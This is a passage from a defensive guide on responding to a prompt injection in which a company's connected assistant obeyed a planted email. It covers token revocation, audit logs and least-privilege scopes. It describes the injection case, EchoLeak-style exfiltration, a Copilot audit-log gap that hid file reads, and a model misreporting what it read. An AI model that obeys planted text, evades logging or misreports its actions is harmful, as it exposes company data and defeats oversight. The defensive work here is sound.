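The last row applies to Ostrey's ticket system, because the assistant signs in there with a service account and no employee gave consent. The administrator has to disable that account in the ticket system or change its password.

### What to save before removing grants

At 10:45 Ostrey's administrator turns off the live actions and takes the app away from all roles. The assistant can no longer read anything for its users, and none of the evidence is gone. The next fifteen minutes go to saving what the later steps could destroy:

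- the planted email with its full headers, copied to a place no assistant can search
- the conversation in which the assistant read the email, including its tool calls
- the index's settings and, if the product allows it, a list of its contents
- the connector's settings, with the actions that were on and the roles that could use them
- a list of all grants and their scopes, because removing a grant also removes the easiest record of what it allowed
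- the identifiers of every key and password attached to the application

The employee may have to supply the conversation, because administrators of ChatGPT Business don't automatically get access to members' private conversations. Eligible Enterprise and Edu customers may have records of the app's requests and responses, and of when accounts were connected and disconnected, but OpenAI tells them to confirm what each app logs before relying on those records.

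The list of grants is quick to export. Google's console produces a file with each application's scopes and number of users, and Microsoft describes a script that writes all consent grants in the organisation to one file. But Google's list of applications can be 48 hours behind, and Microsoft's audit entries take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear, so an export at 10:50 may be missing the events that prompted it. Ostrey should export again two days later and keep both copies. How long Microsoft keeps audit entries depends on the customer's licence, and records of mailbox activity exist only if auditing was on before the attack.

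After an injection, there is little to gain by leaving the assistant running to learn more about the attacker. In Ostrey's case, the attacker isn't signed in to anything, Ostrey already has the email containing the instructions, and each further question to the assistant could trigger those instructions again. Microsoft writes in its guidance on stolen tokens that collecting details can sometimes matter more than responding immediately, but the procedure it then describes puts containment first.

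### Why revoked access can last another hour

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the general method for cancelling tokens, in which an application sends a token it no longer needs to a designated web address. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server supports both, revoking a refresh token should also cancel all access tokens from the same grant.

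Under the standard, an application can cancel only its own tokens, so for a connected assistant the request is expected to come from the assistant's provider. Ostrey normally never sees the tokens, so it has to rely on the provider or remove the grant in the system that holds the data. A successful response is also weak evidence that a token was cancelled, because the server sends the same code for a token it doesn't recognise.

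An access token may keep working after its refresh token is revoked, depending on how the file service checks it. Some tokens are only reference numbers. The service has to check with the authorization server to find out what each one allows, so a revocation takes effect the next time somebody presents the token. Other tokens contain the user, the permissions and the expiry time, protected by a signature. The service can verify the signature without contacting another server, which is fast, but it will accept the token until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either short token lifetimes or a separate channel through which the authorization server can notify the service of revocations.

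Entra ID issues self-contained tokens and has no standard revocation endpoint, according to the security company ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Revoking a user's sessions cancels only refresh tokens, so an access token the attacker already has can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

Suppose somebody has stolen one of Ostrey's refresh tokens and used it at 10:59 to get an access token. At 11:00 the administrator revokes all the refresh tokens. The thief can't get another access token, but the one from 10:59 still works for a period that depends on the platform.

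| Platform and token | Latest time the 10:59 token could work |
|---|---|
| Any service that checks only signature and expiry, 60-minute token | 11:59 |
| The same, with a 90-minute Microsoft token | 12:29 |
| Microsoft service that receives revocation events, token of the matching type | About 11:15 |
| The same service with a 28-hour token, if no event triggers a check | 14:59 the next day |
| Google user token, revoked together with its refresh token | 11:00, plus a short delay |
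| Google service account token, if the account stays enabled | 11:59, or 22:59 with an extended lifetime |

In the first row, the thief has 59 minutes after the revocation, enough to copy 3,540 files at one file a second. If nobody stole the token, those 59 minutes are harmless, because only the assistant holds it and the administrator switched the assistant off at 10:45.

### What Microsoft and Google do about the gap

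Microsoft's separate channel is called continuous access evaluation. Services such as Exchange and SharePoint subscribe to certain events in Entra ID and can then reject a token that has not yet expired. Microsoft lists five such events:

- somebody disables or deletes the user's account
- the user's password changes
- somebody turns on multi-factor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
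- Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk

Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Removing an application's grant isn't one of the events that trigger this response, so an administrator who wants the faster cut-off should also revoke the user's sessions. The user then has to sign in again.

The mechanism works, but few services support it. ERNW could inspect tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and only 33 of those services supported it. An application also has to request the right type of token, and even Microsoft's own programs often didn't. A thief with a refresh token can request the ordinary type and avoid the checks. Other companies can't add the mechanism to their services, so it wouldn't protect another vendor's ticket system.

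Where it did apply, most cut-offs in SharePoint and Teams took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so these figures are rough. Since Microsoft relies on the events to end access, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Only 7 of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens, and an administrator can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency.

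Continuous access evaluation is more limited for applications that act without a user. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes the feature as limited to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's services, and to line-of-business applications whose developers have opted in. For those, disabling or deleting the application's directory entry should end access quickly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how to mark an application as compromised, which should have the same effect. But michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports a test in which a Graph token kept working after the tester deleted the entry, contrary to the documentation. A company that hasn't tested this with its own application should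 assume the token will last its full lifetime.

According to Google, revoking a user's refresh token at its revocation endpoint also revokes the access tokens issued from it, and revoking an access token also revokes its refresh token. Service account tokens can't be revoked, and deleting the key that produced them doesn't affect them. They last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the organisation has allowed longer lifetimes. To stop one sooner, an administrator has to disable or delete the service account, or apply a policy that denies it access.

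When an account is disabled, Google's services reject its existing tokens at once, but Google notes in its developer reference that the services will accept those tokens again after someone re-enables the account. If an administrator disables an account at 11:05, changes the key and re-enables the account at 11:30, a thief can use a stolen token again until it expires. Google therefore advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, or the full extended lifetime if tokens were set to last longer.

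### Disabling or deleting the application

An administrator can block new tokens by disabling an application's directory entry or deleting it. Administrators usually disable it first because this is easy to reverse and preserves the configuration, including the permissions they must list in the next stage of the cleanup. If they delete the entry, its configuration goes into a recycle bin for 30 days and is then lost.

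Microsoft has two ways to switch off an application. "Disable sign-in" works within one organisation and is the one to use for a vendor's assistant, since the vendor owns the application and the customer has only a local entry for it. "Deactivate", which Microsoft introduced as a preview in November 2025, switches off an application for every organisation that uses it and suits an assistant the company built itself. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* warns that the application's owners can turn it back on, so the administrator may need to remove them first. It also states that access tokens already issued stay valid until they expire.

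Ostrey's assistant is a legitimate program that followed a stranger's text. Deleting it would destroy useful records without removing the cause. *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends deletion over disabling for malicious applications, which an attacker set up or took over to stay in the organisation's systems. The organisation has no reason to keep such an application, and an intruder with administrator rights could re-enable it if it were only disabled. If the investigation finds an application that nobody at Ostrey recognises, CISA's advice applies to that one, after the administrator has saved its settings.

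Whichever option the company chooses, it should set an alert that triggers if anyone enables or recovers the application. For service accounts, Google recommends disabling the account, watching for unexpected failures for at least 24 hours, and only then deleting it.

### Replacing secrets in a safe order

For a routine change of keys, Google advises creating a new credential, distributing it to everything that needs it and then revoking the old one. Nothing stops working in the meantime. During an attack, the period in which both credentials work is dangerous, because an intruder who can still read the company's secrets can collect the new one, as may have happened to Trivy. The safe order accepts an outage:

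1. Disable the old credential, along with every other credential that can read the place where the new one will be. If an administrator's own credentials may have leaked, Microsoft advises cutting all routes into the organisation at the same moment.
2. Create the new secret on a clean computer, from an administrator's account that the assistant was never connected to. An intruder who controls a workstation can copy the new credentials as soon as its user signs in again.
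3. Store the new secret where no old credential can reach it. At Ostrey that rules out email and tickets.
4. Remove all the old secrets. An application can have several, so compare them with the identifiers saved earlier. On Google's cloud, also check who holds the role that allows them to generate tokens for the account.
5. Wait until the last old access token has expired, then enable the account and restore the service.

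Ostrey disables the ticket system's service account at 11:05. Creating and storing a new password takes 25 minutes. But if the ticket system's existing tokens last an hour and work again once the account is back on, the assistant has to stay disconnected until 12:05, even though the new password will be ready sooner.

Removing a secret may not cut off access immediately. In May 2026, tests by the security company Aikido found that some Google API keys kept working for up to about 23 minutes after deletion. A newer type of key for Google's Gemini models took about a minute to stop working, and service account keys took about five seconds. The time to write in the incident record is when the old key first fails, which can be later than when someone clicked "delete".

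If the assistant could read many secrets, the company has to decide which to replace first. For secrets kept in a vault (a store for passwords and keys), Microsoft and CISA both recommend starting with those that somebody retrieved, then replacing the others in the same vault, and then those in any other vaults the application could open. Ostrey can apply the same order to its folders, starting with passwords in the files that the assistant opened.

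### How much to switch off

Ostrey's employees can still open their own mail and files while the assistant is disconnected, which limits the disruption. If each of the 260 users loses ten minutes a day without it, the company loses about 43 working hours a day. Management can plan for that loss, but nobody can yet estimate how much another planted email might expose. Disabling employees' accounts would also shut the assistant out, but it would stop employees from working, and Microsoft suggests it only as a short-term measure.

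Whether to disable the ticket system's service account is harder to decide if other software shares it. If the enquiry form on Ostrey's website also creates tickets through this account, disabling the account stops the form, and customers notice. If the system allows it, the administrator could instead deny the account permission to read tickets while letting it create them. On Google's cloud, a deny policy can block sensitive operations without disabling the account.

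When disabling an application would be too disruptive, Microsoft suggests going straight to recovery, which means replacing the application's credentials. That can be reasonable after a credential theft, but not after an injection, because the new tokens would have the same scopes.

A partial cut-off is defensible if there is no sign that a credential leaked and the assistant no longer has all three of Willison's conditions: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Ostrey could disconnect mail and tickets but keep the index running for staff who depend on it, provided that outsiders can't add files to the indexed folders. In Google Workspace, an administrator could restrict the high-risk mail and Drive scopes but still let employees share individual files with the assistant. It could then read a price list that an employee shared, but couldn't search the finance folder.

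Blocking only the finance unit is easy in Google's console, but it would be much harder to defend. The attacker may have sent the same email to sales and purchasing, whose staff can open folders of their own. Until Ostrey has searched every mailbox for the message, it has no basis for assuming that only finance was affected.

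## Listing every grant and credential, and working out what was read

By early afternoon Ostrey's assistant is offline and the administrator has a list of 262 items: the 260 user grants, the connection that fills the synced index, and the ticket system's service account. The list includes only items the company already knew about, and Vercel's employee grant would not have been on a list like this. The administrator now has to look for the rest and then work out what the assistant read that morning.

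### Where to look

No single console shows everything that assistants can reach, so the search has to cover eight places.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's administration page | Apps, actions and connections in the company's own workspace | Other assistants; later changes at the data provider |
| The directory's list of applications | Every application with an entry in the company's directory | Connectors that use a stored key; systems outside the directory |
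| User-level grants | Who approved which scopes for which application | What the application did with them |
| Organisation-wide delegation | Service accounts that may act as any user | Users' own grants |
| Service accounts in each business system | Accounts that software signs in with | Which programs know the password |
| Configuration files and code | Keys that staff pasted in | Keys in mail, tickets and chat |
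| Custom connectors | Connectors that staff built or added | Credentials held by the server behind the connector |
| Personal accounts | What staff report, and what managed browsers record | Approvals on a private phone; files that staff uploaded by hand |

ChatGPT's administration page can be out of date. It shows a Microsoft permission as "Approved" if it was part of the last approval completed through ChatGPT. If somebody later changes the grant in Microsoft's directory, OpenAI tells administrators to review it there. The approval request can also include permissions for actions marked "Upcoming", which ChatGPT doesn't offer yet, so a company that accepted the whole request may have granted access that no current feature uses.

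Names don't reliably identify applications in the directory. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) tried to match applications in Microsoft's stores with their directory entries and found that one product can have several, such as "Zoom for M365" and "Zoom for Teams". They dropped 61 applications because they couldn't tell which entry belonged to which. An administrator should therefore record each application's ID as well as its name, and keep looking after finding one entry for the assistant.

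Organisation-wide delegation, which Google calls domain-wide delegation, is easy to overlook because no employee sees a consent screen. An administrator approves a service account and a set of scopes, and the account can then act as any user in the company within those scopes. OpenAI's administrator-managed Google Drive setup can require it, so a company that has ever had a synced index should check for it. Application permissions on Microsoft's platform give similarly broad access.

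Keys in configuration files are common because setup guides for MCP servers often tell people to put them there. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked. GitGuardian also found that internal code repositories are about six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets written into the code, so a company should search its private code too.

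Custom connectors often have no OAuth grant to list. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 3,233 let anyone call their tools without a credential. If a company's own connectors were similar, a list of OAuth grants would miss about 70% of them. They may differ, since the study could only cover servers reachable over the internet. The administrator should still find out what credential each custom connector's server uses to get the data, because a server that requires no credential from its callers may still hold a database password.

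Personal accounts are the hardest to search. Okta sells a browser plugin that records when somebody grants an AI agent broad scopes. Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* warns that the person signed in to the browser may not be the person who approved the grant. If the company manages the application that holds the data, an administrator can reduce or revoke the scopes. Otherwise somebody has to ask the employee to do it. The plugin works only in browsers the company manages, so the company also has to ask its staff about other grants, and will get better answers if it promises not to punish anyone.

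At Ostrey, the search finds 14 personal connections. Nine were in that morning's export, listed under the names of other assistants that employees had connected to their work accounts. The administrator learned of the other five by asking employees, some of whom had copied work files to private storage and connected an assistant there. The search also finds three forgotten test keys, two in a configuration file and one in the settings of an assistant that Ostrey tried and didn't buy. The list now has 279 items.

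### One approval in the log

*ChatGPT in your inbox*, Graeber's article for the security company Red Canary, shows what a user grant looks like in Microsoft's records. It describes a hypothetical case, using log entries from a test account. On 2 December 2025 the test user, who isn't an administrator, connects ChatGPT to a work account and approves four scopes: Mail.Read, offline_access, profile and openid. Mail.Read lets ChatGPT read the user's mail, offline_access gives it a refresh token, and the other two identify the user.

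Entra ID produces two log entries with the same correlation ID. One records a new application in the directory, and the other records the consent, with the user, scopes, time and IP address. The consent entry also has a field that distinguishes a grant for one person ("Principal") from a grant for everybody ("AllPrincipals"). For a company-wide grant the user's name is blank, so an administrator who searches user by user won't find it.

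The company needs the date of a grant to compare it with the time of an attack, but the grant's record may not include it. The record has fields for when somebody created or changed it, but Graeber has never seen them filled in. If they are empty, the company has to get the date from the consent entry in the audit log, which it may no longer have if the approval is old.

Anyone can name an application "ChatGPT", so Graeber also checks which organisation owns it. In this case the application really was OpenAI's, and the investigation concluded that the activity was harmless. The logs don't show whether staff had their employer's permission to use it.

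Graeber notes that Microsoft's default policy now stops ordinary users from approving Mail.Read, and Longo and colleagues date a similar change in Microsoft's defaults to mid-2025. A company with the default settings should therefore look for user-approved Mail.Read grants mainly among older approvals, because the stricter rule leaves those in place.

### What to record for each item

A list of names isn't enough to decide what to remove. Five fields are, and Ostrey's administrator fills them in for all 279 items. Three of the entries look like this:

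| Field | Ticket system's service account | A personal connection | A test key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | The employee who approved it | Nobody; the developer has left |
| Scopes or rights | Read and create tickets | Read mail; keep access | Read shared files |
| Credential type | Password | Refresh token held by another assistant's provider | Key in a configuration file |
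| Last use | This morning | Yesterday | No entry in six months of logs |
| Data in reach | Every ticket | One mailbox | The company's shared files |

"Data in reach" takes the most work. Microsoft and Google publish tables of the operations each scope allows, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) uses them to compare 919 Microsoft permissions and the scopes of 517 Google interfaces. The tables show that a scope lets an application read files, but not which files a particular employee can open. For a delegated permission, the administrator has to combine what the scope allows with what the employee can open.

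Administrators' own connections need a separate check. Anthropic's guide to its Microsoft 365 connector says that users can't reach other users' private files or mail. ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a post on a personal security blog, argues that this isn't true for people with administrative roles, because a delegated permission carries the signed-in person's own access rights. If Ostrey's IT manager is among the 260, that grant could expose far more data than a salesperson's grant with the same scopes.

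### What applications ask for

Applications often ask for more permissions than they seem to need, so a long list of scopes doesn't show that somebody made a mistake in approving them. Longo and colleagues measured this for applications that connect to Microsoft 365. They found 8,232 in Microsoft's marketplace but could get a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069, some of which came from a university with more than 35,000 users. They had to install applications in a test organisation to see many of the permissions, because the marketplace doesn't show them before installation.

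The 1,069 applications requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. Differences in purpose explain only part of this variation. Almost 40% of the AI translation applications requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than ten.

The researchers sorted the applications into 24 groups by their descriptions and used three statistical methods to find the ones whose permissions differed most from the rest of their group. All three methods picked out the same 139 applications, 13% of the total. To show which permissions were unusual, they gave each one a score. For a permission that an application requests, the score is

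S = log(1/p) / log(N)

where N is the number of applications in the group and p is the share of them that request the permission. In a group of 50, a permission that only one application requests scores 1. If five request it, it scores 0.59, and if half do, 0.18. An administrator with a list of similar applications could work this out in a spreadsheet.

Some of the high scores are hard to justify. The project planner monday.com asked for permission to change how every user in the organisation signs in. Vacation Tracker, which manages staff holidays, asked for permission to edit every employee's calendar and to change users' mailbox settings.

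An unusual permission isn't always excessive, though. The researchers examined eight of the flagged applications by hand and conclude that the method was right about six, but their notes criticise only four for asking too much. They judge Podio's broad permissions reasonable for its purpose. Two others were flagged for using narrow permissions that apply to a single team or chat, which few developers use, and one asked for too little to do its job.

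The method also misses excessive permissions that are common across a whole group of applications. HubSpot and Applauz, which describe themselves as notification tools, can read conversations in Teams, but they scored as normal because many other notification tools request the same permission. The study also covers what applications request, not what they use, so it can't show that a permission is unnecessary.

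*OAuthHub* (2026) found much the same after installing 62 applications from Google's marketplace and comparing the data each one requested with its description. Most requested permission to read or change everything in a service when they needed only a small part of it. Many applications that work with Google Drive, for example, requested broad permission to change files but needed only certain folders or file types. The developers had less choice here, because Google often doesn't offer narrower scopes.

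These results mean that an administrator doing a cleanup can't assume access was necessary just because it was in the vendor's standard request. They also make the scopes column a good way to set priorities. Ostrey starts with items that can read all mail or all files, moves on to those that can change something, and ends with those that only identify the user.

### Why an unused credential may still matter

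An item with no recent activity in the "last use" column may still work, so it isn't safe to ignore. Cloudflare left four credentials in place because it thought they were unused. According to SC Media, 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian found exposed in 2022 still worked in 2025.

An empty log can mean several things. Google keeps most of its log data for six months, so a program that runs once a year may not appear. The log may not cover that kind of access, or the entry may not have arrived yet. A stolen key that hasn't been used also leaves no entry.

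The administrator therefore has two things to find out: whether the credential works, and whether anyone needs it. The first is quick to test. The administrator uses the credential for one harmless request and notes the time, so that nobody later mistakes the test for the attacker. The second needs a reversible switch-off:

1. Save the item's settings and tell the help desk what is about to happen.
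2. Disable the account, key or directory entry, but don't delete it.
3. Watch for failures until the least frequent job that might depend on it has had a chance to run.
4. If nothing fails, delete it. If something does, find the owner and give that program a new credential with only the rights it needs.

Waiting Google's minimum of 24 hours would catch a job that runs every night but not one that runs at the end of the month. A longer wait does no harm, because an attacker can't use a disabled credential either. If one of Ostrey's test keys feeds a month-end stock report, somebody will ask for the missing report, and the administrator will then know who owns the key.

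Some access can't be paused. Removing a user's grant ends it, though the user can usually approve it again, and some systems can delete a key but not disable it. In those cases, the administrator has to use the saved record of scopes to restore access. If a credential may already have leaked, the administrator should revoke it immediately, even though that may break something.

### Could read, did read, and left

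The inventory shows what the assistant was able to open. To judge the damage, Ostrey also needs to know what it opened on that morning and whether any of it went to the attacker. These are three different sets of data:

- *Could read* is everything in the assistant's reach at the time of the attack.
- *Did read* is what the connectors returned to the assistant, whether or not it appeared in an answer.
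- *Left* is what went to somebody outside the company.

The administrator needs to establish what data the assistant could read, what it did read and what left. Each set is normally smaller than the one before it, and harder to establish. No log lists what the assistant could read, so the administrator has to work it out from the grants, the folder permissions and the contents of the index, preferably before colleagues start tightening those permissions. Logs can show much of what it did read. Evidence of what left tends to be scattered and incomplete.

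Before working out what the assistant could reach, Ostrey searches every mailbox for the planted email and finds it in two besides the finance employee's. Activity records show that neither of those two employees used the assistant between the email's arrival and 10:45, and neither has a personal connection. The investigation can therefore focus on what the assistant could open for the finance employee.

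| Record | What an entry shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's audit records for Copilot | The user, the time and each file or message that Copilot used | The text of the question and the answer |
| Microsoft Graph activity log | Each request by an application, with the user, scopes, address and size of the reply | What the reply contained; services that bypass Graph |
| Google's Drive and Gmail logs | Each file or message that Gemini opened | Reading by other assistants, which the OAuth log covers |
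| Google's OAuth log | Which application called which function, and for whom | The name of the file or message |
| ChatGPT's compliance records | Requests to an app and information about the replies | Apps without log support; customers on other plans |
| Mail, sharing and web logs | Messages sent, links created and sites contacted | Often, whether a request carried stolen text |

### Reading Microsoft's and Google's logs

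For Copilot, the useful field is the list of accessed resources, which Microsoft says includes each item's name, location and sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read or changed it. The list also flags items in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. This flag can identify the planted email quickly, but an unflagged item may still contain an injection, since EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detection.

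When Copilot opens a file for somebody, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of the ordinary "file accessed" event, so an investigator has to search for Copilot interactions. Anyone who checks the payroll file only for ordinary access events will conclude that nobody opened it.

The audit log omits the text of the conversation by design, as Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains. The text is available through eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal investigations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found another copy in the user's mailbox, encoded in a hidden compliance record that also lists the files Copilot consulted. An investigator needs the text to look for links, images or instructions that could have carried data out.

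Microsoft's audit log may contain nothing about conversations with an assistant from another company. Microsoft keeps those records only if the customer has turned the feature on. It charges separately for them and keeps them for 180 days.

The Graph activity log is more general and contains every request that Microsoft Graph handles for the organisation, including outside applications' requests for mail and files. Practical 365 gives a short query that filters the log by an application's ID and lists all its requests in order, showing the user and whether each request succeeded. Similar queries find new consents and new passwords or keys added to an application, which is useful if the intruder may have created their own access.

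But Microsoft doesn't collect this log unless the customer sets it up, which requires a paid directory licence and somewhere to store the data. Microsoft estimates about 15 gigabytes a month for 1,000 users, so Ostrey's 400 users would produce about 6. Turning the log on after an attack only helps with later attacks.

The log records the address of each request but not the content of the reply, so a search that returned twenty excerpts may appear as a single line. It also covers only the customer's own organisation, so if an Ostrey employee could open files that a supplier had shared, the requests for those files would be in the supplier's log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Graph Activity Logs Hit General Availability* (2024) points out that some Microsoft services partly or entirely bypass Graph, so an investigator has to combine several logs.

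Since June 2024, when Gemini answers a question from files in Google Drive, the Drive log has included an "item content accessed" entry for each file (Google, 2024). For other assistants, the closest equivalent is the OAuth log, whose entries have the form "application called method on behalf of user", according to Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events*. These entries show that an assistant called the function that downloads a file, and how many bytes it received, but the fields that Google lists don't include the file's name.

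Google's *OAuth log events* states that entries for individual calls are available only in certain subscription editions, mainly the Enterprise and Education ones. Other customers can see that an employee approved an assistant but not what it did afterwards. New fields in the log show whether an AI agent took an action and whether a user approved it, but Google so far fills in the agent's details for only some agents.

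None of these logs separates the employee's requests from the attacker's, because the assistant made all of them with the same token. The investigator has to compare the logs with the saved conversation to see which calls came after the assistant read the planted email, which can be slow. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a benchmark of failures in systems with several AI agents, in which the best of three automatic methods found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. They also cite a study in which agents' own logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Without times, it's difficult to match an agent's steps to the file service's entries.

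Asking the assistant what it read is no substitute. Shah and Kathrotia note that the model can misreport what it read or why it acted. In this case, it may also still have the attacker's instructions in its history.

### Gaps in the logs

In July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed that entries were missing from Copilot's audit log while testing a product that relied on it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot produced the summary but the log didn't show the file. This worked on any file the user could open, and it could happen by accident.

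The researcher reported the problem on 4 July. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had told Microsoft about it a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but told the researcher that it didn't plan to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros then repeated the test with a similar request and found the file correctly logged. That was one test of one kind of request, but it supports Microsoft's account that the gap is closed.

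The fix can't restore log entries that Copilot never created. If a file is missing from the Copilot log for any period before 18 August 2025, that is no evidence that Copilot didn't read it. A malicious insider could have used the gap, and an attacker could have put the same request into planted text.

Other gaps exist because vendors added the records late:

- Gmail entries for messages that Gemini reads began in September 2025, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).
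- Entries for administrators' changes to Copilot agents began in late October 2025, as Microsoft (2025) announced to customers.
- Entries for Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents, began in September 2026, according to Google (2026).

A search for an earlier date returns nothing, and looks exactly like a search in which nothing happened.

Log entries can also arrive late or expire. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists delays of up to a few hours for OAuth entries and a couple of minutes for Drive, and warns that in rare cases an event may never appear. Most entries are kept for six months, but Google's search of email deliveries goes back only 30 days. If a company discovers an injection two months later, that search can no longer show which messages the assistant sent at the time.

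The investigator will be least certain about what data left the company. They can check sent mail, new sharing links, calls to other connectors and any web addresses in the assistant's answers. But in an attack like EchoLeak, the data leaves through an approved Microsoft service, which would look like ordinary traffic in a log that records only site names. Ostrey's web log records only site names, so the company can't rule out that the contents of the finance folder left.

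### When the logs can't settle it

If no complete log covers a route, the company should treat all the data reachable through it as read and replace any secrets in that data. Replacing a password takes a few minutes, even if it turns out nobody read it, and the company can lose the account if it keeps a password the attacker has. Google gave Drift's customers similar advice about their tokens.

A log can narrow the set only if it meets four conditions:

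- It was on before the planted text arrived.
- It covers the route the assistant used, including searches and the index.
- It still has the entries for the whole period.
- It names individual files and messages.

The company should also test the log, as Office 365 for IT Pros did, by reading a known file through the assistant from a test account with no sensitive data and checking whether the entry appears. For Ostrey, this has to wait until somebody can run the assistant safely, without it having access to any planted email.

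GitGuardian found that about 28% of the incidents it studied began with leaks in collaboration and productivity tools, which assistants often read. Scanning software can find keys with a recognisable format, but it is less reliable at finding a password in the middle of a sentence. Searching for words such as "password" and "login" also helps, as does asking the owners of important accounts whether anyone has ever emailed the password. Password reset links that still work also count as credentials.

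The rule is harder to apply to data that can't be replaced, such as salaries or medical records. Telling every customer that their data leaked would be wrong if the assistant opened only three files. For such data, the incident record should separate what the logs show the assistant read, what it may have read, and what a reliable log shows it didn't read. Whether data the assistant may have read requires a notification depends on the law and the contracts involved, so the company's lawyers need the list early.

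When working for Ostrey's finance employee, the assistant could reach 6,000 messages, 31,000 files and 9,000 tickets. The file log lists nine files the assistant opened that morning and three searches it ran, but not the excerpts those searches returned. The ticket system's log contains only the name of the shared service account. Ostrey therefore has to scan everything the assistant could reach for secrets, and it finds 31 passwords and keys that still work. Two of them, including the login for the company's bank portal, are in the nine files. The administrator replaces those two within the hour and the other 29 by the end of the next day.

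## Choosing the smallest set of scopes that still does the job

Ostrey has replaced the 31 passwords and keys that its assistant could read, and the assistant is still off. If the administrator switched it back on with its old grants, another planted email could lead it to the same mail and files. Before staff can use it again, Ostrey has to decide which scopes the assistant needs.

The goal is *least privilege*, meaning that a program has only the access its work requires. Few organisations come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Least privilege is hard to achieve partly because several sets of scopes can each reasonably be called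 the smallest.

### Defining "smallest"

Xu defines the problem in a way that an administrator can apply to a vendor's published tables. M(s) is the set of operations that a scope s authorises. A task T is also a set of operations. A set of scopes F authorises everything that any of its members authorises, and this total is its footprint:

A(F) = the union of M(s) for every scope s in F

F is *sufficient* if its footprint includes every operation in T. It is *minimal* if it is sufficient and no sufficient set has a footprint that is a proper subset of F's. The number of scopes doesn't matter, because one broad scope can authorise more operations than five narrow ones.

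Suppose an assistant has to do four things: search mail, read a message, search files and read a file. An invented vendor offers these scopes:

| Scope | Operations it authorises |
|---|---|
| mail.read | Search mail, read message |
| mail.full | Search mail, read message, delete message |
| files.full | Search files, read file, delete file |
| office.read | Search mail, read message, search files, read file, read calendar, read chat |

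The minimal sets can be found in three steps:

1. For each operation in the task, list the scopes that authorise it. Both mail operations have the list mail.read, mail.full and office.read. Both file operations have the list files.full and office.read.
2. Find every set that contains at least one scope from each list and would stop doing so if any scope were dropped. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets. There are three: mail.read with files.full, mail.full with files.full, and office.read alone.
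3. Compare the footprints, and discard any set that authorises everything another set does and more. This rules out mail.full with files.full, which adds only the ability to delete messages.

Two sets remain. The first, mail.read and files.full, lets the assistant delete files. The second, office.read, doesn't let it change anything but does let it read the calendar and chats. Neither footprint contains the other, so the definition doesn't determine which set to use. The first authorises five operations and the second six, but choosing by count treats deleting a file as no worse than reading a calendar entry. If the vendor added a files.read scope, that scope and mail.read would together authorise exactly the four required operations and would be the smallest set.

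### How often there is no single answer

Xu measured how often a task has more than one minimal set, using tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Each of the 22,305 entries in Microsoft's table links a permission to an endpoint, an address where programs can call Microsoft Graph. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations, which Google calls methods.

The tasks came from the structure of these tables. For Google, a "resource task" consists of all the methods for one kind of object, if there are 2 to 25 such methods. Other Google tasks are random selections of 2, 3 or 5 methods from one service. For Microsoft, a task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses start the same way.

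| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, delegated permissions, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, delegated permissions, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random tasks | 25,020 | 3.4% to 4.0% |

Google divides scopes more finely within each service, which is consistent with its lower rate. The figures describe the vendors' tables, so a company's own tasks could give different rates. The figure for personal accounts is based on only 24 tasks.

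One of the Google cases is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The bigquery scope allows 286 methods in 10 services, and 144 of them count as changing something. The cloud-platform.read-only scope allows 565 methods in 27 services, but only 61 count as changing something. That classification is based mainly on the type of web request, which may explain why a read-only scope has any. A company worried about theft would prefer the bigquery scope, and one worried about damage would prefer cloud-platform.read-only.

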